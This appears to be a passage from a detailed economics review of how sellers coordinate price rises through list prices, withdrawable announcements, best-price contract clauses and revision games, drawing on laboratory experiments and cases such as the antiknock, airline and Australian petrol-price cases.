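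Sellers that collude both announce high list prices whatever their costs. Buyers can't tell whether costs are high, so they offer more. In one of the paper's numerical cases, scaled to dollars, buyers think collusion very unlikely. A buyer that values the product at $90 offers $30 to a seller it believes has low costs and $60 to one it believes has high costs. If both sellers in fact have low costs, collusion doubles the offer. The chosen seller's expected profit from that buyer rises from about $11 to $31, and the buyer's expected gain falls from about $33 to $23.

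Those figures total $54 under collusion instead of $44, because the seller's exact cost varies from sale to sale and it accepts 77 percent of $60 offers but only 55 percent of $30 offers. Harrington and Ye find that this kind of collusion can therefore raise total welfare, which ordinary price fixing generally does not. The buyers are still worse off in this example. Collusion also sends some customers to a high-cost seller when a low-cost one could have served them, which reduces the total gain.

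The conditions are fairly narrow. With the cost figures used here, list prices are informative under competition only if the chance that a seller has low costs is between 45 and 86 percent. If low-cost sellers are rarer than that, they face too little competition to advertise their low costs. If they are more common, high-cost sellers imitate them. Buyers in the model also never learn from past prices, which Harrington and Ye admit is unrealistic for industrial customers.

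American courts have disagreed about whether fixing list prices can work. In a 1992 case about fibreglass insulation, an appeals court called list prices "an awkward facilitator of price collusion" because so many customers got discounts. In a 2014 case about urethane chemicals, another appeals court accepted that announced increases could inflate the starting point for every negotiation. The evidence in the second case included a memo in which Dow Chemical listed its recent price announcements and added "It's Working!!!!!!!" Harrington and Ye's model supports the second court's reasoning.

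A seller also loses little by withdrawing a list price that nobody pays, because it can keep giving its usual discounts while it waits to see whether its rival announces the same increase. Harrington and Ye assume that the sellers already have an understanding, and explain why announcing high list prices would then be profitable. They do not model a seller waiting to see whether its rival follows.

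## What does the option to withdraw add?

The option to withdraw a price rise limits what the leader can lose and gives its rivals a reason to follow. The example of the two sellers charging $10 shows how large both effects can be.

### How sure the leader must be

A loses $160 a day while it is alone at $12, and gains $140 a day once B follows. Let *t* be the exposure time in days, *q* the chance that B follows, and *T* the number of days for which both then charge $12. Leading pays when

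*q* × 140*T* > 160*t*.

If the higher price would last 30 days, success is worth $4,200 to A. The chance of success that A needs then depends on how long it is exposed:

| Exposure time | Cost of the attempt | Chance that B follows must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | $4,800 | 100%, so A should not try |
| 5 days | $800 | 19% |
| 1 day | $160 | 3.8% |
| 1 hour | $6.67 | 0.16% |
| None | $0 | 0% |

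A seller can justify waiting longer for a price that will last longer. If both sellers would stay at $12 for a year, it would be worthwhile for A to wait eight months, as Valassis did, only if A thought the chance of success was above about 76 percent.

Short exposure also lets A keep trying. Suppose each attempt has a 2 percent chance of working, regardless of earlier attempts. A would need 50 attempts on average, costing about $333 if each exposes A for an hour and $40,000 if each exposes A for five days. In practice the chance probably falls after each failure, since A learns something about B every time B stays put. But A can still afford many failures when each exposure lasts only an hour.

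Exposure also makes each seller want the other to raise its price first. While A waits alone at $12, B earns $360 a day more than A. *A Theory of Tacit Collusion* (Harrington, 2011) models firms that all know their rivals will at least match a price increase, but have no shared understanding of who should lead or at what price. Their price settles below the best one they could have sustained. If leading costs nothing, neither seller has this reason to wait.

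The size of a price increase also affects whether a cartel can sustain it. *Price Staggering in Cartels* (Gerlach and Nguyen, 2019) studies cartels whose members raise their prices one after another, so the leader loses sales at first. When the firms are moderately patient, the cartel can sustain only increases that are neither too small nor too large. A small increase presumably earns too little to make up for the leader's lost sales, while a large one makes it too attractive to keep the old price. Shortening the time the leader spends alone at the higher price should ease both problems.

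### Why the rival might follow

Suppose B knows that A will go back to $10 after *t* days if B has not moved. By refusing, B earns an extra $200 a day until A gives up, and nothing extra after that. By matching at once, it earns an extra $140 a day for as long as the higher price lasts. If B looks *H* days ahead and expects $12 to last that long, matching beats refusing when

140*H* > 200*t*.

If *t* is five days, B needs to look only a little more than a week ahead, but if *t* is eight months, it needs to look more than eleven months ahead. If A would never withdraw, B would do better to refuse no matter how far ahead it looked.

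B can also stay at $10 until just before A gives up, and then match. This would earn B $60 more per day of delay than matching immediately, or $300 over five days. A should therefore expect to bear the full exposure cost even if its proposal succeeds, so the first formula includes 160*t* whether or not B matches. If B always matched immediately or not at all, A would need a 16 percent chance of success at five days instead of 19 percent. Stalling is risky for B if it doesn't know when A will give up, and B gains nothing by stalling if A isn't exposed.

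None of this removes the temptation to undercut later, so the threat to return to $10 for good still has to deter it. Quick detection also helps here. If A notices the cut within an hour and responds, B gains $2.50 from it and loses $140 on every later day.

### Raising a price before the deadline

The best-known argument that such proposals cost sellers nothing comes from the market for antiknock compounds, lead additives that raised the octane of petrol. The FTC brought a case over the makers' pricing practices. Their contracts promised customers 30 days' notice of any increase in the list price. Plott (1986), in *Dimensions of Parallelism*, explains how that promise could help the sellers coordinate. A firm that gave 40 days' notice left its rivals ten days to announce the same increase for the same date. If they didn't, the firm had to retract its increase, because it had also promised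 its customers to match any lower price. The rivals therefore could not expect to undercut the leader, and had to choose between an increase for everyone and no increase.

*The Effects of Advance Notice and Best-Price Policies* (Holt and Scheffman, 1985) describes what might happen in that window. Firm A announces a 10 percent price increase 32 days before it takes effect on 30 April. Firm B announces a 5 percent increase for the same date. Before the notice deadline on 31 March, A comes down to 5 percent, B goes up to 10, or they meet in between. Lawyers for the government called this "advance-advance notice".

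Grether and Plott (1981), in *The Effects of Market Practices in Oligopolistic Markets*, concluded that under this arrangement list prices should rise to the lowest of the firms' preferred common prices. Holt and Scheffman set out the reasoning. Suppose an increase takes effect on day *T* and firms must announce it at least *k* days before. A firm that announces slightly before the deadline still has time to rescind the increase, so it loses nothing by proposing any increase it would like everyone to adopt. The others will follow as long as they too would be better off with everyone at the new price. List prices should therefore keep rising until one firm no longer wants a higher common price.

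For example, let demand be *P* = 120 − *Q*, where *P* is the price in dollars and *Q* is the total number of units two firms sell of an identical product. At a common price, each firm sells half. A firm whose units cost $30 each earns the most at a common price of $75, while a firm whose units cost $50 each earns the most at $85. Both gain from every price increase up to $75. The low-cost firm refuses to go higher, and the other must match its price or lose its customers. Farm (2013) similarly concludes that in consumer markets, the firm that prefers the lowest price sets the price for everyone.

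This is a much better result than Farrell's players got when they disagreed about which option to choose. Each player favoured a different option, and they could end up with neither. Here the firms agree on the direction of every step until the last few, and the one that wants to stop can decline to follow.

The firm that wants the lower price can impose it only if it has enough capacity to take customers from a rival that charges more. Holt and Scheffman give an example where it lacks that capacity. Demand is 10 minus the price. One firm has no production costs and can make six units, while the other has costs of 3 per unit and can make five. At a common price, the first firm would do best at 5, where it would sell 2.5 units and earn 12.5. But if it charges slightly less than 3, the competitive price, its rival won't match, and the first firm sells all six units and earns nearly 18. The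 second firm then charges 3.5 to the remaining customers, so no common price emerges.

The free proposal works only if every rival has time to see it and respond before the deadline. Ten days was plainly long enough, but a firm that announces its increase an instant before the deadline gives its rivals no time. The argument also leaves out customers, who might stock up before the increase or start looking for another supplier.

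### Discounts from the announced price

A more serious problem is that buyers may not pay the announced list price. Contracts usually required notice only for price increases, so a firm could join an announced increase and then offer discounts. Prices in Grether and Plott's experiment stayed well below the level their argument predicts, and Holt and Scheffman wanted a theory to explain why.

In the model, firms announce list prices and adjust them until the deadline. They then sign contracts with customers, may offer discounts, and produce what they have sold. Each firm discounts whenever that would raise its profit, without considering the next round of contracts.

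With the same demand and both firms' costs at $30, the list price goes to $75 if a regulator bars discounts. Each firm sells 22.5 units and earns $1,012.50, which is the most they can earn together. If firms can discount freely, a firm that charges $74 takes the whole market and earns $2,024. Its rival has the same incentive, so the price falls to about $30, where neither makes a profit. A free proposal is then worth nothing, because the list price it produces doesn't last.

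Two contract clauses can protect the list price. A most-favoured-customer clause guarantees a buyer the lowest price the seller offers anyone. A meet-or-release clause obliges the seller to match a rival's lower offer or let the buyer go. Holt and Scheffman call the combination a best-price policy. Both clauses seem to favour the buyer, and an individual buyer has good reason to want them.

The matching and refund terms discourage discounts because a firm that cuts its price wins no customers from its rival and must refund its own earlier buyers. If A cuts its price from $75 to $74, B's customers ask B to match the cut, and B does. A sells only the one extra unit that the market buys at $74. It earns $44 on that unit and refunds $1 on each of the 22.5 units it has already sold, or $22.50 in total, so the discount is still profitable. At a list price of $60, each firm sells 30 units. A cut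 to $59 would bring in $29 of profit on one more unit but require $30 in refunds, so neither firm cuts its price.

The highest price that survives is therefore $60. Economists call this the Cournot price, which results when each firm chooses how much to produce and takes its rival's output as given. The clauses lead to this price because B keeps its 30 units whatever A charges.

The $60 price holds only if the two firms split the market exactly equally, because a firm with fewer than 30 units would have less to refund and would gain by discounting. At lower prices, the split can be less equal. At $50, for instance, neither firm discounts as long as each sells at least 20 of the 70 units.

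The outcome changes if a firm can offer a discount to only some of its rival's customers. Suppose both list prices are $60, and A offers $56 to its own customers, to the buyers of two of B's units, and to new customers who want four units at that price. B can match the offer, but its most-favoured-customer clause would then force it to charge all its customers $56. Even if B won half of the new business, it would sell 32 units at a profit of $26 each and earn $832. If it releases the buyers of the two units instead, it sells 28 units at a profit of $30 each and earns $840. B therefore releases them, and A earns $936 instead of $900.

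The clause was meant to prevent discounts, but it now discourages B from matching them. At any list price above the competitive one, some firm gains from a selective discount, as long as the firm that discounts wins more new business than a rival that matches would. The price therefore ends up close to $30.

| After the announcement, firms may offer | Highest price that lasts | Profit of each firm |
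|---|---|---|
| No discounts | $75 | $1,012.50 |
| The same discount to all buyers, with best-price clauses | $60 | $900 |
| Selective discounts, even with best-price clauses | Close to $30 | Close to zero |

The last row has exceptions. If all buyers are identical and both firms have the same constant costs, prices up to $60 survive selective discounts too. If every customer buys from both firms, selective discounts are impossible, because a discount to one firm's customers reaches all of the other's. Holt and Scheffman point out that nearly all customers in the antiknock market bought from both of the largest producers, Ethyl and Du Pont. This guaranteed buyers the lowest price available, but it may also have helped to keep that price high.

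The published version, *Facilitating Practices* (Holt and Scheffman, 1987), reaches the same conclusions. But $60 is the highest sustainable price only if the firms consider just their current contracts. If the two firms expect to compete again, the threat of a price war can support $75 without any contract clauses. A firm that undercuts earns about twice as much for one round and nothing afterwards, so it won't undercut if its discount factor δ is at least about 0.5. The model is best read as showing what announcements and contracts can do without such threats.

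It also leaves open which of the practices matters most, since the firms use all of them together. *Dynamic duopoly with best-price clauses* (Schnitzer, 1994) separates them. In one version of Schnitzer's model, customers sign binding contracts and can delay a purchase for one period. Most-favoured-customer clauses are then enough to sustain Cournot profits without advance notice, because buyers who see a seller depart from the agreed price wait for the price war they expect. When new customers keep arriving, meet-or-release clauses are more powerful. Sellers can keep the monopoly price until the last few periods, even if only one of them offers the clause.

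Schnitzer shows that a high price can be stable without announcements, but assumes that sellers and buyers already share the expectations that make it stable. Announcements are still useful because they give sellers a way to arrive at those expectations.

### Changing one's mind until the last moment

Grether and Plott treat the period before the deadline as a chance for sellers to raise their planned prices together, but sellers could equally use it to undercut each other. Suppose A and B will sell for one day only, and can change their planned prices until midnight. Both plan to charge $12. If both know that their last chance to change is at 11.59, each will switch to $10 then, when the other can no longer respond. Knowing this, neither has a reason to stay at $12 at 11.58, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier minute.

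In *Revision Games*, Kamada and Kandori (2020) find a way to avoid this problem. In a revision game, players prepare actions in advance and can revise them when random opportunities arise before a deadline. Everyone sees what the others have prepared, but only the final choices count. The paper applies the idea to the orders that traders submit before a stock exchange opens and to the policies that parties announce during a campaign.

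Random timing helps because no player knows which chance to revise will be its last. A seller that undercuts with *t* hours to go keeps its gain only if no further chance arrives, which has probability e^(−λ*t*) if chances arrive at an average rate of λ an hour. Otherwise both sellers can revise again, and the other drops to the competitive price. The sellers can sustain a planned price if the gain from undercutting, multiplied by e^(−λ*t*), is no greater than the expected loss from this punishment.

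Even so, A and B could not sustain $12 if they could only charge $10 or $12. Any plan they made would end with a stretch at $10. Just before that stretch, undercutting would bring almost no punishment, since both were about to drop to $10 anyway. They need to lower the price in small steps, so that the gain from undercutting shrinks faster than the punishment.

Kamada and Kandori (2019), in *Cooperation in Revision Games and Some Applications*, work this out for two shops at opposite ends of a street. Customers live evenly along it and prefer the nearer shop. Suppose a customer values the product at $10, walking the whole street costs $5, and the shops have no production costs. The competitive price is $5, and the best price for the two shops together is $7.50. If chances to revise arrive once an hour on average, the best plan of this kind is to choose $7.50 until about 14 minutes before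 the deadline. After that, a shop that gets a chance to revise with *t* hours left chooses

*p* = 5(4e^(*t*/2) − 3),

which falls smoothly to $5 at the deadline. Usually no chance arrives in those 14 minutes, so the shops open at $7.50 about 79 percent of the time.

On average the shops earn 96 percent of what full collusion would bring. Competition alone would have earned them 67 percent, so they close 89 percent of the gap between competition and full collusion. If walking the street costs only $1, customers care less about which shop they use, and the shops close only 36 percent of the gap. If customers don't care at all, the shops close none of it. A tiny price cut then wins every customer, however low the price already is, so the temptation to undercut no longer shrinks faster than the punishment.

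The two firms in Holt and Scheffman's example sell identical products, so a revision game in prices would not help them. But *Revision Games Part I* (Kamada and Kandori 2018), an earlier version of the theory, reports that firms choosing quantities in a revision game can earn 97 percent of the fully collusive profit. Best-price clauses make firms that set prices behave as if they were choosing quantities, so the clauses and revision games might reinforce each other, though neither model includes both.

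Laboratory evidence on revision gives that idea little support. *Strategy Revision Opportunities and Collusion* (2016) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants played the same market game repeatedly, with or without chances to revise their choices. The chance to revise strongly increased collusion when the game resembled price competition but had no effect when it resembled quantity competition. Because the pairs played repeatedly, the experiment is only an indirect test of a theory about people who meet once.

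How much last-minute defection matters depends on what happens after the deadline. In another of Kamada and Kandori's examples, two samurai guard a village that bandits will attack once, on an unknown night. Each evening, each samurai sees whether the other has come to the gate. Each would rather hide while the other fights, but if one hides tonight, the other won't come to the gate tomorrow. With the payoffs in the example, and no other reason to discount the future, both keep coming if the chance of an attack on any given night is at most two in three. Uncertainty about when the single fight will happen has the same effect as repeated meetings.

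The airlines filed fares on a regular daily schedule, so they could usually tell which filings would be the last before a first ticket date. By itself, that would have tempted an airline to withdraw its increase in those last filings, but a rival left alone at the higher fare could return to its old fare a day later. Makers of antiknock compounds could also cut prices after the notice deadline. A firm that withdrew at the last moment therefore gained a short advantage at most, and firms in both industries expected to keep competing for years.

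### Is an easy promise to withdraw also easy to doubt?

If A can drop its proposal at any time, B may reasonably question whether to take it seriously. The usual advice in bargaining is instead to make a promise hard to escape.

That advice is right for the two firms deciding whether to invest in software. If firm 1 invests irrevocably, firm 2 knows that its own investment will pay, and it follows. In the pricing example, an irrevocable move to $12 would backfire, because B would believe A and stay at $10. B needs to believe that A will stay at $12 if B follows and will leave that price if B doesn't. An option to withdraw makes the second part believable.

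B may still doubt the first half, but acting on a doubtful promise is often worth the risk. If B raises its price and finds that A has gone back to $10, B loses $160 a day until it reacts. If A is sincere, B gains $140 a day for 30 days. If B can react within a day, it should follow an otherwise free proposal when it thinks A is more than 3.7 percent likely to be sincere. If B can react within an hour, the threshold falls to 0.16 percent. The leader's thresholds in the first table are almost the same, because a follower that can also withdraw is in a similar position. The follower's one-day threshold is slightly lower because B loses the $160 only if A is insincere, while a leader loses it either way.

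The objection is stronger when the follower responds slowly. Suppose A has no interest in lasting cooperation and wants only to lure B up to $12 and undercut it. If B takes a day to respond, A earns an extra $200. With no exposure, A loses nothing when the trick fails and can try it on anyone. If A must first spend a day alone at $12, the trick costs $160 and, with an even chance that B follows, brings in only $100 on average. A sincere seller with the same chance expects $2,100 from 30 days at the higher price, so it would accept the $160 cost. It would tolerate up to 13 days of exposure, while about 15 hours is enough to deter the insincere seller.

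Some exposure can therefore make a proposal more persuasive, if it is brief enough. A sincere seller in this example would accept Delta's few days of exposure in 2012, but Valassis's eight months would be far too long. If B can respond within an hour, the lure earns A only about $8, and B needs proof much less.

Free proposals could become so common that rivals ignore them. A seller that posts a hundred price increases a day and withdraws them all gives its rival little reason to examine the next one. The airlines largely avoided this because they treated the filings as bargaining and answered with counterproposals. An understanding between sellers that breaks down may also be fairly easy to repair. In a laboratory market studied by Friedman, Huck and colleagues, participants learned that rivals quickly matched a move away from cooperation and also matched a return to it.

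## Do such announcements raise prices in laboratory markets?

The antiknock case prompted economists to test these practices in experiments with people. Grether and Plott built laboratory markets with a structure and practices like those in the case, including advance notice of price changes and most-favoured-customer clauses. They wanted to know whether the practices weakened price competition or whether having only a few sellers was enough to weaken it. Plott consulted for the FTC on the case, and the agency paid for some of the early experiments.

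Prices rose in markets with the practices, but it is unclear how much announcements contributed to the rise. Cason and Davis (1995) point out in *Price Communications in a Multi-Market Context* that Grether and Plott tested advance notice only in combination with the other practices. Later researchers studied announcements on their own.

In most of these experiments, students play the sellers. Each posts a price for the period, a simulated buyer buys the cheapest units first, and the experimenter pays the students according to their profits. The experimenter also sets the costs and demand, and so knows the true competitive and monopoly prices. Wellford (1993), in *Antitrust*, counts this among the main advantages of the method, since investigators of a real market can only estimate those prices.

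### Three sellers who could only post numbers

According to Cason and Davis, announcements had little effect on prices in two early experiments. In Holt and Davis (1990), three sellers took turns suggesting a price, and the other two could only agree or disagree. The effect on prices soon wore off. Cason (1995) let each seller announce a single price before trading and found no discernible effect. Cason also gave sellers a minute to post and change as many prices as they liked. This worked slightly better, but the effect was still weak and temporary.

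That comparison suggests that letting sellers revise their announcements adds little when they can exchange only prices. Revision had a much larger effect in the 2016 experiment on strategy revision, but each seller there faced only one rival.

Cason and Davis thought announcements might work better in a setting more like the airlines'. Their three sellers competed in three markets at once, and each had a cost advantage in one "home" market, like an airline at its hub. In five of the ten sessions, sellers could post and change prices in all three markets for two minutes each period, and the prices posted when time ran out became binding. In the other five, sellers submitted only final prices.

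The competitive price was 150 cents in laboratory money, and the buyer would pay up to 300. Prices averaged 78 cents above the competitive level with the two-minute phase and 36 cents above it without. Sellers captured about 40 percent of the possible gains from collusion with the phase and 15 percent without it. With five sessions of each kind, this difference is significant only at the 10 percent level. It was largest in the middle of the sessions. Without announcements, prices fell early and then recovered, so the gap had narrowed by the last five of the twenty periods.

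Sellers rarely used the announcements to communicate with each other. One student, who had taken part before, asked the experimenter for permission to talk to the others because they could make money by cooperating. The experimenter refused. The student then opened many periods by posting 300 in every market, and dropped to 200 or 150 when the others undercut. This is close to the textbook scheme of proposing a high price and punishing sellers who undercut it, but the other two never responded, and prices drifted down towards 150.

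Prices were highest in a session where two sellers kept their prices near 300 and tolerated a third who regularly undercut them. Over the last ten periods, the undercutter took 42 percent of the profits and the other two took 29 percent each. Announcements may therefore have made some sellers more willing to tolerate a rival's undercutting, which is different from agreeing on a price.

Practice mattered about as much as announcements. Students who had taken part in an earlier session captured 20 percentage points more of the possible gains, while announcements added 19 points. The university where a session took place made a difference of 35 points, probably because almost all the students at one of the two had used the trading software before.

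### Two sellers and larger groups

In *The Relative Efficacy of Price Announcements and Express Communication for Collusion*, Harrington, Hernan Gonzalez and Kujal (2016) compared announcements with free conversation. They recruited 242 students and put them in groups of two, three or four, which stayed together for at least 40 periods. The competitive price was 54 or 55, and the best common price for the sellers was 102.

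Some groups could not communicate. In others, each seller could announce one price at the start of a period. The announcements appeared simultaneously, and nobody could revise them. The remaining groups had 60 seconds of written chat. Every seller then chose an actual price without seeing the others' choices. The table gives average prices in periods 21 to 40, by which time most students understood the game.

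| | No communication | One announcement each | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two identical sellers** | 69.5 | 79.5 | 98.9 |
| **Two sellers with different costs** | 63.0 | 70.6 | 99.5 |
| **Three identical sellers** | 56.3 | 57.7 | No groups |
| **Four identical sellers** | No groups | 59.2 | 93.4 |

The average of 79.5 for two identical sellers covers pairs with very different prices. In five of the twelve pairs, both sellers settled on the same high price, often close to 102. Another five pairs stayed near the competitive price, apart from some failed attempts to leave it. Because the pairs differed so much, the increase from 69.5 is not statistically significant in a comparison of the pairs' averages, though it is in a regression that uses every period. Pairs that could make announcements charged the same high price in 45 percent of the later periods, compared with 18 percent for pairs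 that could not.

Two sellers with different costs also charged more when they could make announcements, and here the increase was clearly significant. But they did not settle on a common price or any other stable pattern. Harrington and colleagues suggest that the higher prices may reflect failed attempts to collude. If so, customers can pay more even when a proposal fails, and an investigator who looks only for steady, identical prices would miss the increase.

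The difference in costs was small. One seller could make 18 units cheaply and the other 6, and both would have chosen 102 as their common price. Identical sellers can charge the same price and split the customers equally, but unequal sellers may need to agree on how much each will sell, which they cannot communicate through an announced price.

Pairs of sellers who had unequal costs and could chat found several ways to share the market. In seven of the twelve pairs, both sellers settled on the same price, near 102. In another pair, the sellers took turns: one charged 102 while the other stayed out of the market. In a third arrangement, the sellers charged 90 and 82, and the seller charging 82 limited its sales so that both earned exactly the same profit. One more pair took turns at 145, a price so high that they sold very little.

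With three sellers, a proposer faces an extra difficulty. Even if the announcement convinces both of the others that seller 1 means to raise its price, each may still hesitate because it doubts that the other was convinced. Chat apparently overcame this difficulty even in groups of four, half of which averaged 102 or more in the later periods.

Fear of going first seems a less likely explanation for why the larger groups failed. With three identical sellers, each earned 352 a period at a price of 54 and would have earned 1,120 at 102. A seller that went to 102 alone would have sold nothing and given up the 352. If success would bring 20 periods at the high price, raising the price alone for one period was worthwhile if it had at least about a 2 percent chance of succeeding. The students may not have worked this out, although they had a profit calculator on their screens.

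Two identical sellers don't always collude either. Brunekreeft and McDaniel (2008), in *Cheap Talk and Investment Cycles*, had pairs of students choose how much to produce over 20 periods. When both could first send one message about their planned output, prices over the last few periods averaged 12.85, almost exactly the Cournot price of 12.80 and well below the cartel price of 14.60. But a cartel would have raised each seller's profit only from 31.2 to 31.8, so the students had very little reason to collude.

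### What conversation adds

In *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, Cooper and Kühn (2014) studied what sellers must tell each other for collusion to last. Student participants met a new partner in each of 20 rounds. Each round had two periods, and in each period both players chose a low, medium or high price.

The payoffs made cheating tempting unless the other player would punish it severely. Two players who chose High in both periods earned 180 each. A player who undercut with Medium in the first period earned 114 in that period, and finished with 144 if both then chose Low or 204 if both then chose Medium. A proposal to choose High was therefore credible only if it came with a threat to respond to cheating with Low.

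For the first ten rounds nobody could communicate, and by the tenth only 4 percent of players chose High in the first period. Cooper and Kühn then introduced messages, except in a control group. Some players could only tick boxes suggesting a first-period price for each player. Their collusion rose at first but had almost vanished by round 20. Others could also tick boxes saying what should happen in the second period if the first did not go as proposed. They colluded little more, and only 12 percent chose High in the last round.

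The players who ticked boxes made one proposal each and could not change it after seeing the other player's. Only about half of these pairs made matching proposals, while nearly all pairs who could chat reached an agreement. A chance to revise would presumably have helped more of them agree, but it would not have stopped them from breaking their agreements. They did so often, and Cooper and Kühn blame this cheating for the collapse. Players who could have used the boxes to threaten Low usually chose a punishment too mild to deter cheating.

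Chat before the first period worked better, although collusion fell until round 17 before recovering. In round 20, 72 percent of players chose High. In an earlier version of the paper, Cooper and Kühn (2009) reported that both players chose High in 56 percent of pairs in that round. The recovery is statistically significant, but it took place in the last three rounds, so nobody knows how long it would have lasted.

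Explicit threats seem to explain much of it. Players who received one were an estimated 26 percentage points less likely to cheat, after allowing for what else the pair discussed. Those who sent one were 40 points less likely to cheat, though they may have been planning to cooperate anyway. Players who promised to be trustworthy cheated less, but their partners did not.

Collusion was highest when players could chat again between the two periods. In theory, the second chat should have ruined collusion, because once one player has cheated, both do better by forgiving and choosing High, so a threat of Low is no longer believable. Victims did forgive more often, with 65 percent going on to choose High, compared with 45 percent without a second chat. But they also scolded the cheater in more than half of these chats, and players apparently disliked being scolded enough to keep their word.

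### Messages that rivals discount

A student may also ignore a proposal because it costs nothing to make. *The Value of Cheap-talk and Costly Signals in Coordinating Market Entry Decisions* reports an experiment in which participants decided whether to enter a market. They exaggerated their intention to enter when signals were free and signaled more honestly when they had to pay, but neither kind of signal improved coordination much.

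Pricing experiments offer more support for the idea that a proposal is persuasive when the seller risks some loss by making it. Harrington and colleagues report, in a review of earlier work, that prices tended to be higher when sellers had to pay for each message or risked a fine for communicating, although not every study found this. The sellers in all of these studies faced a fixed charge or a possible penalty, whereas a seller that actually raises its price loses customers to the rival it hopes to persuade.

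The effect of an announcement also depends on what the listener expects. *Only the illusion of possible collusion?* describes an experiment with payoffs like those of the two sellers at $10. Only players who thought that they and their rival shared a goal drew correct conclusions from the rival's free signals. The researchers concluded that such talk is more likely to be ignored than to lead to collusion. That conclusion seems too strong for two identical sellers who meet repeatedly, given the five pairs that reached a high price by exchanging single numbers.

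### From students to firms and software

These results suggest that eight airlines with different costs should have had little success with announcements. Harrington and colleagues acknowledge this gap between their findings and the airline case. One explanation is that the government overstated what the airlines achieved. Another is that the airlines' filings were much closer to chat than to a single number, since they included packages, counterproposals and labels. Cason and Davis's experiment had several markets but no last ticket dates, and sellers could send only offers.

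Airlines also risked less by believing one another than laboratory sellers did. A laboratory seller that trusted a false announcement lost a whole period's sales, because all sellers chose final prices simultaneously. An airline that filed a future fare risked only about a day alone at the higher price. None of these experiments varied only the time a seller could be alone at a higher price, so they don't directly measure how much it helps to let sellers withdraw faster.

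Students may be better stand-ins for managers than one would expect. Wellford reports that executives from General Electric, Chicago stock traders and managers of natural gas companies generally behaved much like students in laboratory markets. Paying participants more usually made their behaviour less variable without changing the average. Attitudes to the law are harder to reproduce. In one experiment that Wellford describes, students and prisoners were equally ready to rig bids when there was no penalty. Once the experimenter introduced a random fine, the students worried about its size, while the prisoners focused more on how rarely it was imposed.

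Time is probably a bigger limitation. Students had about two hours to learn the market, the software and one another's habits, while firms have years and a program can run through thousands of rounds in an afternoon. Two identical sellers who could make announcements set the same high price in 4 of their first 20 periods and 9 of the next 20, so some of the pairs that failed might have succeeded with more practice. Groups of three did not improve in this way.

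A pricing program that responds only to numbers is roughly like the students who could announce a price but not explain it. A language-model agent that can send messages is closer to the students who could chat, and could state a threat as explicitly as they did. The comparison is loose, since the students who chatted refrained from cheating partly because they disliked being told off.

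## Where else have sellers tested price rises they could take back?

In laboratory experiments, a seller that raised its price alone lost customers for a whole period. Petrol retailers in Sydney could raise the price at one station out of dozens, see within hours how rivals responded, and lower it again the same afternoon.

### Petrol stations that went up for an afternoon

In August 2014 Australia's competition regulator, the ACCC, sued the data company Informed Sources and five petrol retailers: BP, Caltex, Woolworths, Coles Express and 7-Eleven. The retailers sent Informed Sources each station's price, in most cases every 15 minutes and otherwise every 30, and received one another's prices in return. The ACCC alleged that a retailer in Melbourne could use the service to propose a price rise, watch the response, and quickly withdraw the rise if too few rivals followed. It did not estimate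 the effect on prices, but noted that an extra cent a litre would cost Australians about $190 million a year. The parties settled, so no court ruled on the allegation.

Petrol prices in large Australian cities move in cycles. Retailers undercut one another for weeks, until prices approach the wholesale cost, and then raise them by about 20 cents a litre within a few days. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023) report in *Informed Sources and the Role of Platforms for Facilitating Anticompetitive Communication* that these jumps used to come predictably on Thursdays. After 2009 they could come on any day, usually 30 to 35 days apart, yet the big retailers still raised prices together. To do that, they had to settle on both a day and a price each month.

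The Melbourne data are confidential, so Byrne and colleagues studied Sydney, where the same five retailers ran 448 of the 694 stations. From August 2016, the state government's FuelCheck service published Sydney station prices in real time. Three of the four researchers had worked for the ACCC on the Informed Sources case, and the fourth had worked for 7-Eleven.

They call a brief rise at a single station a flare. The table shows what happened before one general increase in April 2017, with prices in cents per litre.

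| Time | Price changes |
|---|---|
| 4 April, 10–11 am | Woolworths raises three stations to 137.9 |
| 4 April, 2 pm | Caltex raises one station to 137.9 |
| 5 April, 1 pm | Caltex raises one station to 133.9 for three hours |
| 6 April, 11 am | BP raises one station to 137.9 |
| 6 April, noon | BP raises 16 stations to 137.9 and one to 139.9 |
| 6 April, 1 pm | Woolworths raises seven stations to 139.9 |
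| 6 April, 2 pm | Caltex raises eight stations to 139.9 |

By the morning of 5 April, Woolworths and Caltex had cut prices again at their four stations charging 137.9. Hundreds of stations went to 139.9 over the following days. Woolworths had tried 137.9 two days earlier, but it moved to 139.9 an hour after one BP station posted that price, although 16 other BP stations were charging less. This is good evidence that Woolworths was watching individual BP stations and treating the highest price as the offer.

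The evidence from the other increases is less direct. Byrne and colleagues found 132 signals before 18 general increases, or about seven per increase. In 59 percent of cases, the station's price exactly matched what the same retailer later charged across most of its network. But they counted a station's price rise as a signal if it was more than 5 cents in a day, came in the week before a general increase, and fewer than 15 stations had such a rise that day. The station didn't have to lower its price again, so some of the 132 may just have been early increases. A retailer that had already chosen its next price and started with a few stations would also produce exact matches. The researchers don't report how often isolated jumps happened at other points in the cycle.

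The choice of stations fits the idea that retailers wanted to lose few sales when they signalled. On average, 28 percent of the big retailers' stations sent at least one signal, and each additional rival within 500 metres made a station 5.6 percentage points less likely to send one. An earlier estimate of how readily drivers switch stations implies that a station next to a competitor would lose essentially all its sales after a typical price jump. Retailers also spread the signals across stations. Of the 89 stations that sent a signal, 62 did so only once, which gave drivers little chance to learn which ones to avoid.

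Withdrawing the price rise cost Caltex very little. Even if the station that charged 133.9 sold nothing for those three hours, Caltex would have lost about 1/640 of a day's sales, assuming the 80 Caltex stations in the study each sold the same amount every hour. It would have lost an even smaller share of a normal day's profit, because retailers send flares when prices are already close to wholesale cost.

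Without a shared database, rivals would have had trouble noticing a cheap flare. A retailer would have had to raise its price either at a busy station, where both rivals and drivers could see it, or at a quiet one, where rivals might miss it for hours. Informed Sources let subscribers search one another's prices, while drivers got data only twice a day and with geographic limits. FuelCheck was open to everyone, but few drivers would search hundreds of stations for a single station's price jump.

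Informed Sources said its service gave retailers accurate, timely data for their decisions. That explains why retailers exchanged prices, since they need to know their rivals' prices to undercut them, but not why a retailer would raise the price at a single station by 20 to 30 percent for an afternoon. A pricing error or a test of local demand could explain one such rise, but errors would rarely match the retailer's next price to a tenth of a cent.

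Laboratory groups of three or more sellers achieved little by announcing single numbers. The Sydney retailers had an advantage because they had raised prices together about once a month for years. They already expected an increase and needed only a number to settle its size.

### Perth, where each price lasted 24 hours

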